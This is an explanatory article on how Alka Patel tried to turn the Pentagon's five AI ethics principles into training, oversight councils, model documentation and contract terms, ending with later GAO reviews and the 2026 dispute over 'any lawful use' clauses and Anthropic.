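# Alka Patel on putting the Pentagon's AI ethics principles into practice

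## Alka Patel's job at the Pentagon and the five AI principles

Alka Patel is a lawyer from Pittsburgh who served as the first head of AI ethics policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the US Department of Defense (DoD) set up in 2018 to speed its adoption of artificial intelligence. She worked there from January 2020 to 1 October 2021. On 24 February 2020, a few weeks after she started, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI: it is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles fit on half a page, and an engineer or contracting officer would not have known from them what to do differently. Patel's job was to work that out and get the rest of the Pentagon to do it.

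### Patel's career

Patel trained as an engineer before she turned to law. Her biography for the Thrival Festival, a Pittsburgh event, lists a degree in materials science and engineering from the University of Pittsburgh, and a law degree and an MBA from Duquesne University. She spent nine years in private practice as a patent attorney. She then worked at the bank BNY Mellon as a managing director and senior counsel, where she drafted and negotiated commercial contracts and handled privacy and risk.

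From there she went to Carnegie Mellon University to help start its Risk and Regulatory Services Innovation Center, an $11 million venture with money from the consulting firm PwC. Gerson (2018), in *Patel Works To Foster Innovative Business Solutions*, described the center as connecting companies that had problems in information security or public safety with academics who might solve them. Patel ran it day to day, first as deputy director and later as executive director. In July 2019 she also became a research intern at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

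Patel had been on the JAIC's policy team since January 2020, according to her LinkedIn profile, as cited in Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics*. A year later she was still "head of artificial intelligence ethics policy" in a DoD news story, reprinted in MilitarySpot's *DoD Incorporating AI Ethics Into Systems Engineering* (2021). By the end of April 2021 she was speaking in public as chief of responsible AI, the title Brown (2021) gave her in *How Responsible Artificial Intelligence Is Shaping the Future*. Responsible AI, the program she ran, is the Pentagon's name for the whole effort to carry out the principles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still used that definition in October 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, its review of the program.

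Patel announced her departure in a LinkedIn post on 1 October 2021. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted her as writing, "There is still much more to do." FedScoop's *Former Department of Defense head of AI ethics joins Comcast* noted that she left before the final implementation of policies she had helped draft, and with no known successor. At Comcast, the cable company, she became vice president for government and external affairs in a region centered on Pennsylvania, where she worked on broadband access. She has commented on AI since then, including on outside AI tools for MIT Sloan Management Review, but has had no part in running the Pentagon's program. The DoD dissolved the JAIC in 2022 and gave its work to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

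### Why the Pentagon wanted principles

In August 2019 the JAIC had about 60 employees and a budget request of $268 million. Its director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said that a year earlier it had a skeleton crew, no funds and no home. MilitarySpot's *DoD Seeks Ethicist to Guide Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), another reprinted DoD story, lists its early projects, which were mostly uncontroversial: predicting when Seahawk helicopters need maintenance, helping with wildfires and floods, and automating office work. The biggest project planned for the next fiscal year, on "maneuver and fires" (moving forces and shooting), was closer to combat and included swarming systems and target development.

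Shanahan had come to the JAIC from Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. Google worked on Maven but declined to renew its contract in 2018 under pressure from its employees. In a news story archived by CIMPLE (2020), Shanahan later said that if the project had had stated principles and been open about its aims, "maybe we would have had a different outcome." He was guessing about Google's staff, many of whom objected to the work itself, but his comment shows that the principles were meant for Silicon Valley as well as the Pentagon from the beginning.

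Another reason was the defense authorization act for 2019, which required the official who coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, in practice the JAIC's director, to help develop ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations. American forces already worked under the Constitution, the law of war and treaties. The Department of Defense argued in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* that this framework still held, but that AI "raises new ethical ambiguities and risks" that rules written for technology in general do not settle.

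The Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel of 16 technologists who advise the secretary of defense, drafted the principles. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* describes a 15-month study that included two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, with guests ranging from retired four-star generals to arms control activists. More than 100 experts gave their views, and the public submitted almost 200 pages of comments. The board also tested its draft in a tabletop exercise and in a classified session where participants challenged it using current intelligence about AI in warfare. On 31 October 2019, it voted in public for the five principles and 12 recommendations for carrying them out.

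Several of those recommendations were for the JAIC. The board wanted it to sort the Pentagon's uses of AI by ethical, legal and safety risk, so that mature tools in low-risk jobs could move ahead quickly while others got closer scrutiny. The JAIC would also assess whether the Pentagon was applying the principles properly and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. The board proposed that a steering committee oversee all of this and report to the deputy secretary of defense, several levels above a policy lead such as Patel.

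### What the five principles require

Under the *responsible* principle, DoD personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board traced that responsibility from the people who set a system's requirements, through the commanders who use it in combat, to the investigations that follow a suspected violation of the law of war. The Board complained that organizations often look for the responsible person only after something has gone wrong. A team building a system would have to decide in advance who is responsible for each stage of the work, and tell commanders enough about how the system behaves to make an informed decision about whether to use it.

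The *equitable* principle commits the Pentagon to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The board avoided the word "fair" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. It also noted that some bias is useful, since a targeting system should favor hitting combatants and sparing civilians. The board worried more about personnel systems. A model that selects people for promotion learns from past promotions and may repeat whatever was wrong with them. A team would have to check the model's data and results for unwanted bias and give service members a way to dispute its assessments of them.

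*Traceable* means that the relevant personnel understand the technology, how engineers developed it and how it works, and that auditors can examine the methods, data sources and design documents. The board recommended datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it suits, and model cards, which are similar documents for trained models. Both were then fairly new in industry. A team would have to keep these records from the start of development, and log who uses the finished system and for what purpose.

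A *reliable* system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service. The board judged traditional testing insufficient for machine learning systems that keep learning after deployment, partly because their proper uses can be very difficult to define. A team would have to write down what its system is for, test it for that purpose, and test it again when new data changes the model.

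The *governable* principle covers a system's ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability of people to shut it off. Shanahan said, as NDTV reported, that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. The board did not call for every AI system to have a complete off switch at every moment. It reasoned that some existing weapons cannot be called back after a certain point, and that holding AI to a higher standard could constrain the Pentagon. A team would have to work out how its system might fail and build in a safe way to interrupt it.

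Esper did not adopt the board's wording unchanged.

| Principle | The board's draft, October 2019 | The adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings are responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | DoD personnel are responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimize unintended bias |
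| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system | Relevant personnel understand the system |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness | Test safety, security and effectiveness |
| Governable | Human or automated shutdown if a system shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior" |

The DoD replaced the draft's "should" with "will", which made the principles sound more binding, but it also cut parts of the draft. The loss of "outcomes" looks the most serious, because a team can show judgment and care at every stage and still produce a system that does great harm. The law of war still applies to commanders, but the principle no longer explicitly makes the people who build a system responsible for its results. On the day of the announcement, officials conceded that they still had to work out "who is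 held responsible" between writing the software and fielding it, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020).

The change in the traceable principle from technical experts to "relevant personnel" made Patel's task larger. Technical experts are a small group, and most know how to read a model's documentation. The new term could include commanders, operators, lawyers and buyers.

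### The promise of "an ethicist"

On 30 August 2019, before the board had finished its work, Shanahan said at the Pentagon that one of the JAIC's open positions would go to an ethicist with "a deep background in ethics". He said the Pentagon's lawyers would then look at how to build that person's work into the institution. The announcement drew a lot of press coverage.

On 24 February 2020, Shanahan told reporters that he had filled the position, but he did not name the person. Nextgov confirmed that it was Patel, and reporters asked whether she was the promised ethicist. The JAIC's spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, would not say. According to Defense One, he said that Shanahan had always intended to hire a team for AI principles and governance.

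This is hard to reconcile with what Shanahan said in August, which was about one position and one person. He again referred to one person in February, when he said he had followed through on his commitment "to hire someone to lead our work" on the principles, as MeriTalk reported. Patel's background is in contracts, patents and risk management, and the closest she had come to a post in ethics was her time at the Montreal institute. But she was a reasonable choice even without the revised history. By February the Pentagon had its principles but lacked someone who could turn them into contract terms, procedures and training, and Patel was a lawyer who had spent years on commercial contracts and corporate risk.

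Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also thought that a team made more sense. She said that one person with the necessary technical, ethical, legal and operational knowledge, and the skill to get things done in the Pentagon's bureaucracy, would be "a unicorn". She welcomed the hiring as a first step. The second was to make sure that the team had the power "to guide and influence AI development and deployment", and she was waiting to see whether the new hires would be "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy". She also wanted them to leave Washington and spend time with the forces in the field, and hoped they had a good travel budget.

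Sheppard's test is better than asking whether Patel counted as an ethicist. It is also hard to pass, because a policy team can publish a lot without changing any system.

### What officials promised in February 2020

The officials who presented the principles also said what would follow. They promised five kinds of product:

- procurement guidance
- technological safeguards
- organizational controls
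- risk mitigation strategies
- training measures

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, expected guidance on how to bring in data, how to build and test algorithms, and what operators should look for when a system has unintended effects. The military services and the combatant commands, which run operations around the world, would all take part.

It was less clear who would produce these products. Nextgov reported that they would come from a subgroup of the Pentagon's AI Executive Steering Group, and that officials refused to name the steering group's members or say who led the implementation plan. Abrahamson said that the JAIC's own teams would develop them and make them "available to the department". Patel was on the JAIC's policy team and also led a subcommittee on responsible use that included the military services, so she was involved in the work by either account. But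 the official announcement made the JAIC only "the focal point for coordinating implementation", and a coordinating office can offer guidance to the Army or the Navy without having the power to enforce it.

The officials' strongest promise was that the DoD would not field AI that failed to meet the principles. Keeping it would have required someone to judge each system against the principles, with the authority to hold back any that failed.

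Shanahan wanted at first to use "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask contractors how they planned to meet each of the five principles at some point during development and testing. He described these as early conversations with industry and said, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it."

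## Training staff, setting up oversight and documenting models

In the spring of 2020, Patel started a course for JAIC staff and a committee for the rest of the Pentagon. Work on documentation tools began later that year, and the main policy document came out only after she had left.

### The Responsible AI Champions

The course was a nine-week pilot called Responsible AI Champions, for 15 people from across the JAIC. FedScoop compared it at launch to a pilot Microsoft had run for its own AI guidelines. The plan was to train people in different jobs and send them back to their teams as advocates for the principles.

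Patel told MeriTalk that the group included people from human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and the teams that ran the JAIC's AI projects. At least one member seems to have come from a contractor. Hypatia Project's *Setting the Standard for AI Ethics at the JAIC* congratulates the firm's cybersecurity director for representing the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for building AI, and for writing some of the training materials.

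The mix of jobs made sense because much of what the principles require is outside an engineer's control. A budget officer helps decide whether there is money to test a system again after it enters service. An acquisition officer decides whether a contractor must hand over its design documents. If only the engineers had taken the course, these officers would not have known to fund the retesting or require the documents.

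Specialists from several fields taught the weekly sessions, which combined presentations with case studies and small-group discussions. Patel said she wanted "an experiential learning process for the cohort rather than a lecture series". Participants worked out what each principle meant for their own jobs. The JAIC also expected them to help define the principles in engineering terms and then teach their colleagues.

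When the course ended in July 2020, the JAIC announced the course's "proven initial success" and very positive feedback from participants, but published no measure of either. Feedback in the last week of a course mostly shows whether people enjoyed it. A better test would have been whether their teams' contracts or test plans had changed six months later. The closest thing to such evidence comes from Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing and evaluation, who took the course. She said in FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance* (August 2020) that her staff had tried to build ethics "into every piece of the test and evaluation process". She added that few JAIC projects were mature enough to have gone through every type of test.

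Patel was by then talking to the military services about expanding the program. In January 2021 the JAIC announced that she would launch a round for the wider DoD that spring, but there is no public sign that it took place. The JAIC did include some AI ethics in an October 2020 training pilot for acquisition and product managers. In May 2021 it was also ordered to train the members of a new oversight council, a small but more senior group, with material based on the Champions course. Patel had less than two years for this work, though Shanahan had called training the department on AI "a journey of five to 10 years".

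### The Subcommittee and the Working Council

Patel's team launched the Responsible AI Subcommittee in March 2020. It had about 50 members from all the major parts of the DoD and met every month that year. JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* describes the subcommittee's work as "a variety of efforts associated with policy and governance processes" but mentions no resulting decisions. The meetings gave Patel a contact in each service, which she needed because she could not give the services orders. But FedScoop found in August that discussion of how to apply the principles was still happening mainly inside the JAIC.

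The next body had more senior backing. On 26 May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's second-ranking official, signed the memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), creating the Responsible AI Working Council under the JAIC's director. She gave the military departments, the Joint Staff and more than a dozen other offices 14 days to each name a representative, who had to be a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of similar rank. The other offices included those that handle the budget, buy weapons, test them and give legal advice, as well as the inspector general's.

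Hicks also gave the council 120 days to send her recommendations on putting Responsible AI into the rules for buying AI, and until 1 October 2021 to present a plan for finding and training experts. The council's largest job was to write a strategy for the whole department.

This was a clear improvement on a subcommittee that depended on the goodwill of its members. But Hicks described the council as an "initial" body for "input and coordination" and left its later role to be defined in the strategy. A colonel on such a council can report what the Army is doing but usually cannot commit the Army to do something else. The memorandum also gave the council no power to stop the Pentagon from fielding a system that failed the principles, although officials had promised in February 2020 that it would not field such systems.

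### Project Salus and the model card

Patel said that many of the five principles "are rooted in sound engineering practices". If she was right, a team could meet much of what the principles require by keeping better records. Her first tool for this was the model card, a form covering a trained model's purpose, data, testing and weaknesses. The JAIC wrote it, as the Defense Innovation Board had recommended.

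The JAIC tried the card on Project Salus, which it built during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the JAIC, Salus was a prototype dashboard that predicted where critical supplies might run short. It was used by the National Guard and Northern Command, which runs US military operations in North America. Salus was a sensible first case because it involved no weapons but drew on many data sources, and a wrong forecast could have sent supplies to the wrong place.

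The following example is an illustration and does not describe the card that the JAIC wrote. Suppose that a tool predicts, for each postal code, whether people will start panic buying in the next three days, and that planners use it to decide where to send food and water. The team could fill in the card like this:

| Principle | What the team should record |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Who approved the model for use, and which officer decides where supplies go after seeing a forecast |
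| Equitable | Which areas the sales data covers poorly, such as those with many small shops that take cash, and the error rate in each kind of area |
| Traceable | Where the data came from and when, how the team defined "panic buying", and who changed the model and why |
| Reliable | The goods, time span and type of emergency that the team tested, the results, and uses to avoid, such as hurricanes |
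| Governable | Which signs of failure should lead planners to switch the tool off, who may do it, and what they will use instead |

The test results on the card need particular care. Say the team tests the model on 1,000 postal codes, and panic buying occurs in 50 of them. The model flags 80 postal codes, 40 of them wrongly, and misses 10 real cases, so it is right about 950 of the 1,000, or 95 percent. A model that never predicted panic buying would also be right 95 percent of the time, so the team should report that half of the alarms are false and that the model misses a fifth of the real cases.

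It should then break down the misses. If 35 of the 50 real cases were in cities and the model missed 3 of them, its failure rate there was about 9 percent. The other 7 misses came from only 15 rural cases, a failure rate of 47 percent. A planner who saw only the overall figure would trust the model too much in rural areas.

The forecasts could also cause the panic buying they predict, a risk that falls under the governable principle and that tests on old data would not reveal. Residents may rush to the shops if they learn that the military expects panic buying in their area, or if they see its trucks arrive. The team should record this as a possible unintended consequence and state who may see the forecasts.

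A card like this takes days of work, and a busy team will skip it if nobody asks for it. The JAIC therefore planned to make the card part of the normal workflow for all its projects. It was also developing a risk assessment and a harms analysis, in which a team would work out whom a system could hurt and how. It wanted to build these tools, with checkpoints, into the Joint Common Foundation, so that developers would find them in the software they already used. Building them in was probably the best idea in Patel's program, because it did not depend on every developer having taken a course. But in January 2021 the harms analysis and the checkpoints were still plans, and the JAIC did not report what the Salus card had revealed.

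### Waiting for the written guidance

In August 2020 the JAIC expected to give employees across the department a detailed guide within six months. The guide would explain each principle and how it applied to any AI system, from office software to lethal weapons. In January 2021, with about a month left, the JAIC was still describing a strategy and implementation document that it would produce later.

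Patel said that "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy" if the policy was to be "meaningful and impactful". She wanted a guide that the JAIC could update, with direction from the center and enough autonomy for the military services to work out their own practices.

The case for autonomy is strong because a model that forecasts helicopter repairs needs different tests from one that picks out targets, and the people who run each program know it far better than a small policy team in Washington does. The case for waiting is weaker. Officers who do not understand a rule may well treat it as paperwork, as Patel feared, but busy people often learn a subject because a rule makes them. Her training had reached few people outside the JAIC by early 2021, so waiting for understanding across the whole DoD could have delayed a policy for a very long time.

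Hicks set a deadline in her memorandum of May 2021. She reaffirmed the five principles and added six "foundational tenets", which are areas of work for the organization:

- *Governance*: each part of the DoD, and the DoD as a whole, sets up oversight and makes clear who is accountable.
- *Warfighter trust*: the people who use a system get training, and the DoD tests the system, monitors it in real time and collects feedback from users.
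- *AI product and acquisition lifecycle*: teams manage risk from the first design to the end of a system's service, with common tools and guidance.
- *Requirements validation*: officials write Responsible AI into the formal requirements that say what a new system must do.
- *Responsible AI ecosystem*: the DoD works with universities, industry, other agencies and allies.
- *AI workforce*: the DoD recruits, trains and keeps people who can do all of this.

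Four of these closely follow the headings the JAIC had used in January to describe Patel's program: people, processes, partnerships and policy. The tenets on warfighter trust and requirements go beyond those headings. The requirements tenet may be the most powerful of the six, because a program office designs and tests a system against its requirements. A principle that isn't written into them is easy to leave out when money or time runs short.

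Hicks wanted a first version of the strategy in 90 days and a final version in 150, which made the final version due on 23 October 2021. Patel left three weeks before that deadline. The DoD published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022, eight months late and about 16 months after the JAIC had expected to deliver its guide.

The JAIC had promised employees an explanation of what to do. The Pathway instead lists 64 pieces of work, called lines of effort, and assigns them to offices across the DoD. Many involve developing the tools, processes and resources that teams would need to apply the principles. Contracting officers who had been waiting since 2020 mostly received a plan for producing the help that the JAIC had promised.

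### What GAO found in 2026

The Pathway kept the division of labor that Patel had described. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC, provides guidance and policy, while the military services and agencies carry out, staff and fund the work. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing their own Responsible AI leads, a role similar to Patel's Champions.

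GAO's review of October 2026 is the best outside evidence on how this work has gone. GAO surveyed ten parts of the DoD about one AI project each: the five military services under the Pentagon, three agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The DoD had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO warned that its findings on these ten cannot be generalized to the rest. Officials were also describing their own projects, so any bias in their answers probably makes the projects look better than they were.

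Most of the ten had at least begun to apply the tenets, and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. But four officials said that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse part of this, but it is a weak excuse for the requirements because officials normally write those near the start.

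Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the results were uneven because the tenets are in "a memo" and "not a department instruction". An instruction is a standing Pentagon rule that assigns duties and sets procedures. Hicks wrote that the department "will implement" the tenets, but a program manager who ignored them did not violate an instruction.

This weakness goes back to Patel's time and fits her preference for building understanding before setting policy. She could not have issued an instruction herself, and her successors had almost five years to get one issued. Still, her approach needed the Pentagon to make the guidance binding later, and it never did.

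The survey also supports part of her diagnosis. Officials told GAO that they could apply Responsible AI better if they had more access to expertise, or to staff who knew the guidelines. The Champions program was meant to supply such staff. Documenting models has turned out to be harder than the Salus trial suggested. An Air Force respondent said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the review, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A team cannot fill in a model card if the model's maker will not explain how it works. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

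The staff shortage came later. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The CDAO told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganized. The Pentagon had moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025, so its head no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. Patel caused none of this, but her design made it more damaging, because the services do the work themselves and rely on the center for advice, which three people cannot give on 378 projects.

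Responsibility for the Working Council's lapse is more mixed. CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes GAO's text. They blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the DoD told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what others had done. Later officials let the meetings stop, but the council has also never had a charter setting out its purpose and how often it meets. Hicks left that question open in 2021, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again. Most of the survey fell within the gap, so the ten projects may look somewhat worse than they would have a year earlier.

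The Pathway is well behind schedule. CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, EconoTimes reported, which leaves 55 percent complete. The DoD's target was 56 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024 and 76 percent a year later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The same article notes that the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was becoming established. The JAIC similarly called the Champions pilot a success in 2020 without measuring what it changed.

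GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. The DoD agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, but the review had come out only eight days earlier. The DoD has had longer to act on a recommendation from December 2023, when GAO asked it for a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, which it would need to know before it could train them all. The DoD partly agreed, and in August 2024 it said it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had told GAO nothing further.

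## Extending the principles to contractors and allied militaries

The five principles apply to everyone in the DoD but to no one outside it. Companies build many of the Pentagon's AI systems, and their engineers have to document a model's training data only if the contract requires it. American forces also fight alongside allies, whose officers answer to their own governments. Patel could use contracts to hold the companies to the principles, but she could only try to persuade the allies to follow them.

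### Principles in requests for proposals

Shanahan had wanted to start by asking contractors optional questions about the principles, but the JAIC soon tried something a little firmer. On 18 May 2020, the JAIC and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $800 million order for AI to support warfighting. Nine days later Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, said the center had begun trying out "those ethics policies" in its requests for proposals, the documents that tell companies what an agency wants to buy. MeriTalk called the award one of the DoD's first attempts to do this.

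A request for proposals is a good place to start because companies competing for work have a reason to answer carefully. But a bidder can write well about ethics and then deliver a system with no documentation, unless the contract also lists the documents it must hand over. The government also needs people who can judge the answers. The JAIC's October 2020 training pilot for acquisition managers was a small step toward that.

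In April 2021 the JAIC sought companies to prepare data for use in AI. Breaking Defense's *JAIC Seeks Commercial Partners For AI Data Prep* (2021) described ethics and security as focal points of the request, which came with a guide for startups and small businesses. Data preparation was a sensible place to raise ethics because the people who clean and label the data decide much of what a model learns, and an auditor will find it very hard to reconstruct their choices later if they leave no record.

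### The procurement pilot of 2021

The JAIC's next step was to test a review of its own purchases. It had already set up Tradewind, which the JAIC (2021) described as an online environment for developing efficient ways to buy AI, and hired the nonprofit Indiana Innovation Institute to run it. After Hicks signed her memorandum in May 2021, the JAIC used Tradewind to ask outsiders about tools and expertise for Responsible AI, as it announced in its *Request for Information (RFI) Release* (2021).

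The pilot followed in late July. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Pilot a Responsible AI Procurement Process* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2021) described a review to ensure that AI the JAIC acquired was in line with the principles. Patel called such a process "essential for creating the necessary safeguards" (Edwards, 2021, *JAIC Announces Responsible AI Procurement Pilot; Alka Patel Quoted*).

The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2017, supported the pilot. It said the work would build on an earlier workshop and on its partnership with the World Economic Forum. The Forum's guidelines for governments that buy AI, *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), cover what to consider before acquiring a system and include help for officials who write requests for proposals. The guidelines were for governments in general, so the JAIC still had to adapt them to military work.

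The following example shows what such a review could check. It is an illustration, not the JAIC's own procedure. Suppose that a company offers the Army a finished tool that predicts which helicopters need repairs. Someone reviewing the draft contract would want to know:

- whether the company must hand over records of its training data and tests, or may keep them as trade secrets
- whether the Army may test the tool on its own helicopters before paying for it
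- whether the company must tell the Army when it retrains the model, and who pays for the new tests
- who keeps the logs, and whether investigators can read them after a crash
- how mechanics will schedule repairs if they have to switch the tool off

The Army would struggle to add these terms after signing a contract, because the company would then have little reason to agree to them. In 2025, an Air Force official told GAO that contractors' models lacked transparency, which is the kind of problem a review before purchase could have caught.

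The JAIC expected the pilot to lead to clear guidance. Military Embedded Systems reported that it would also set expectations for companies that wanted to work with the Pentagon. But the JAIC does not appear to have published any results. Patel left about two months after the announcement, and the JAIC closed the following year, so the pilot may have lost the people who cared about it.

### Interoperability of culture and principles

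Armed forces use "interoperability" to mean the ability of different units or systems to work together, as when two armies can use each other's radios. Patel thought the Pentagon should apply the idea more widely. At an industry event in early 2021, she pointed out that its suppliers may have their own principles and processes. She said there was a need to discuss "interoperability from a cultural perspective" and how the two sides' processes and principles fit together, so that they could trust each other. MeriTalk quoted her as calling this "such a complex conversation".

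A company might test a language model for harmful answers before releasing it to the public. If the Army wants to use the model to summarize intelligence reports, it needs to know how often the model leaves out important facts. Even if the company tested carefully and kept good records, the Army could use almost none of the results.

Conflicts between the principles themselves are harder to resolve. A company with rules about what its products may do will want some assurance about how the military will use them. Google's departure from Project Maven had already shown what could happen without such assurance. Neither better documentation nor a shared testing process would have settled its employees' objections.

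After moving to Comcast, Patel returned to the subject on an expert panel for MIT Sloan Management Review. She strongly disagreed that Responsible AI programs "effectively address the risks of third-party AI tools", meaning tools from outside the organization.

Her first reason was that the programs are still "nascent". They depend on an organization's structure, policies, expertise, staff and money, which mature at different speeds. Patel also argued that a buyer and a supplier can have tools and documents that are meant to address the same issue but work differently in practice, so someone has to reconcile them. Finally, a tool that was acceptable at purchase may not remain so as technology and regulations change, so the buyer needs a way to keep evaluating the tool and updating its use.

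Patel was writing about organizations in general and did not mention the Pentagon. But she had run one of these programs, and her frank answer suggests that better requests for proposals would solve only part of the problem.

### Little guidance for buyers

The Pentagon's record after she left supports her. On 29 June 2023, more than three years after the Booz Allen award and nearly two after the procurement pilot, GAO reported that many parts of the DoD were acquiring, developing or using AI, but that the DoD had issued no department-wide guidance on acquiring it. Inside Defense reported GAO's warning that this "fragmented approach" risked waste and inefficiency. GAO was concerned with buying AI well, and ethics was only part of that. But if there was no common guidance on buying AI, contracting officers could not have found the principles in it.

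The DoD Inspector General's evaluation of the CDAO's "Governance and Acquisition Process" (2024) was originally meant to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI. The evaluators found enough unfinished work on strategy and policy that they covered only those, and left acquisition for a possible later evaluation.

The biggest gap was in the rules about the CDAO itself. Hicks had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive defining the office's powers. Two years after that deadline, the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. The CDAO did finish a separate plan for carrying out its AI strategy before the evaluation came out. But the inspector general found that other parts of the DoD were unclear about what the CDAO was responsible for. The inspector general also noted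 that the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit was voluntary, which left program offices free to ignore it if they wanted to buy AI quickly.

### "Any lawful use"

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since 2025, took a different approach to contractors' principles in its AI strategy. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy on 9 January, wrote that the DoD must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It is unclear whether they met that deadline.

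A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its product. Patel had talked about aligning the Pentagon's principles with those of its suppliers. Under the new clause, a supplier's principles no longer apply if they forbid something the law allows.

The Pentagon's case is mainly about who should decide. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, argued that no single company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither has much say over a company's terms of service. The case is also practical, because a commander who depends on a model in an operation needs to know that the vendor will not restrict it halfway through.

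The companies have a case too. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors of "tension with common commercial safety guardrails" and told them to check the clause against their promises to other customers. A developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. If it refuses to let customers use the model in autonomous weapons, it may be making a moral judgment, giving a technical warning that the model is not good enough, or both.

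These arguments reached a crisis with Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses of its models, and the company refused two days later. In March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

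A federal judge in California ruled that summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel decision made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.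 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

Michael is right that a company should not write the military's rules. But that does not oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose, and suppliers in other industries turn down work they dislike. The judges in the majority were concerned more narrowly with the continued use of a model already inside the Pentagon's systems. If a supplier can change such a model and disagrees with its customer about the model's purpose, the customer has some reason to worry.

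The clause also makes the Pentagon's own program more important. A supplier that accepts the clause can hold the Pentagon only to the law, so any further restraint has to come from inside the DoD. The DoD adopted the five principles because it thought the law alone was not enough. Hegseth's strategy does not mention them, but the clause does not release DoD staff from them. The reliable principle, for example, calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and "any lawful use" does not meet that standard. A project can still follow the principle under the clause if it defines its own use and tests for it, but GAO's review of October 2026 gives little assurance that every project does.

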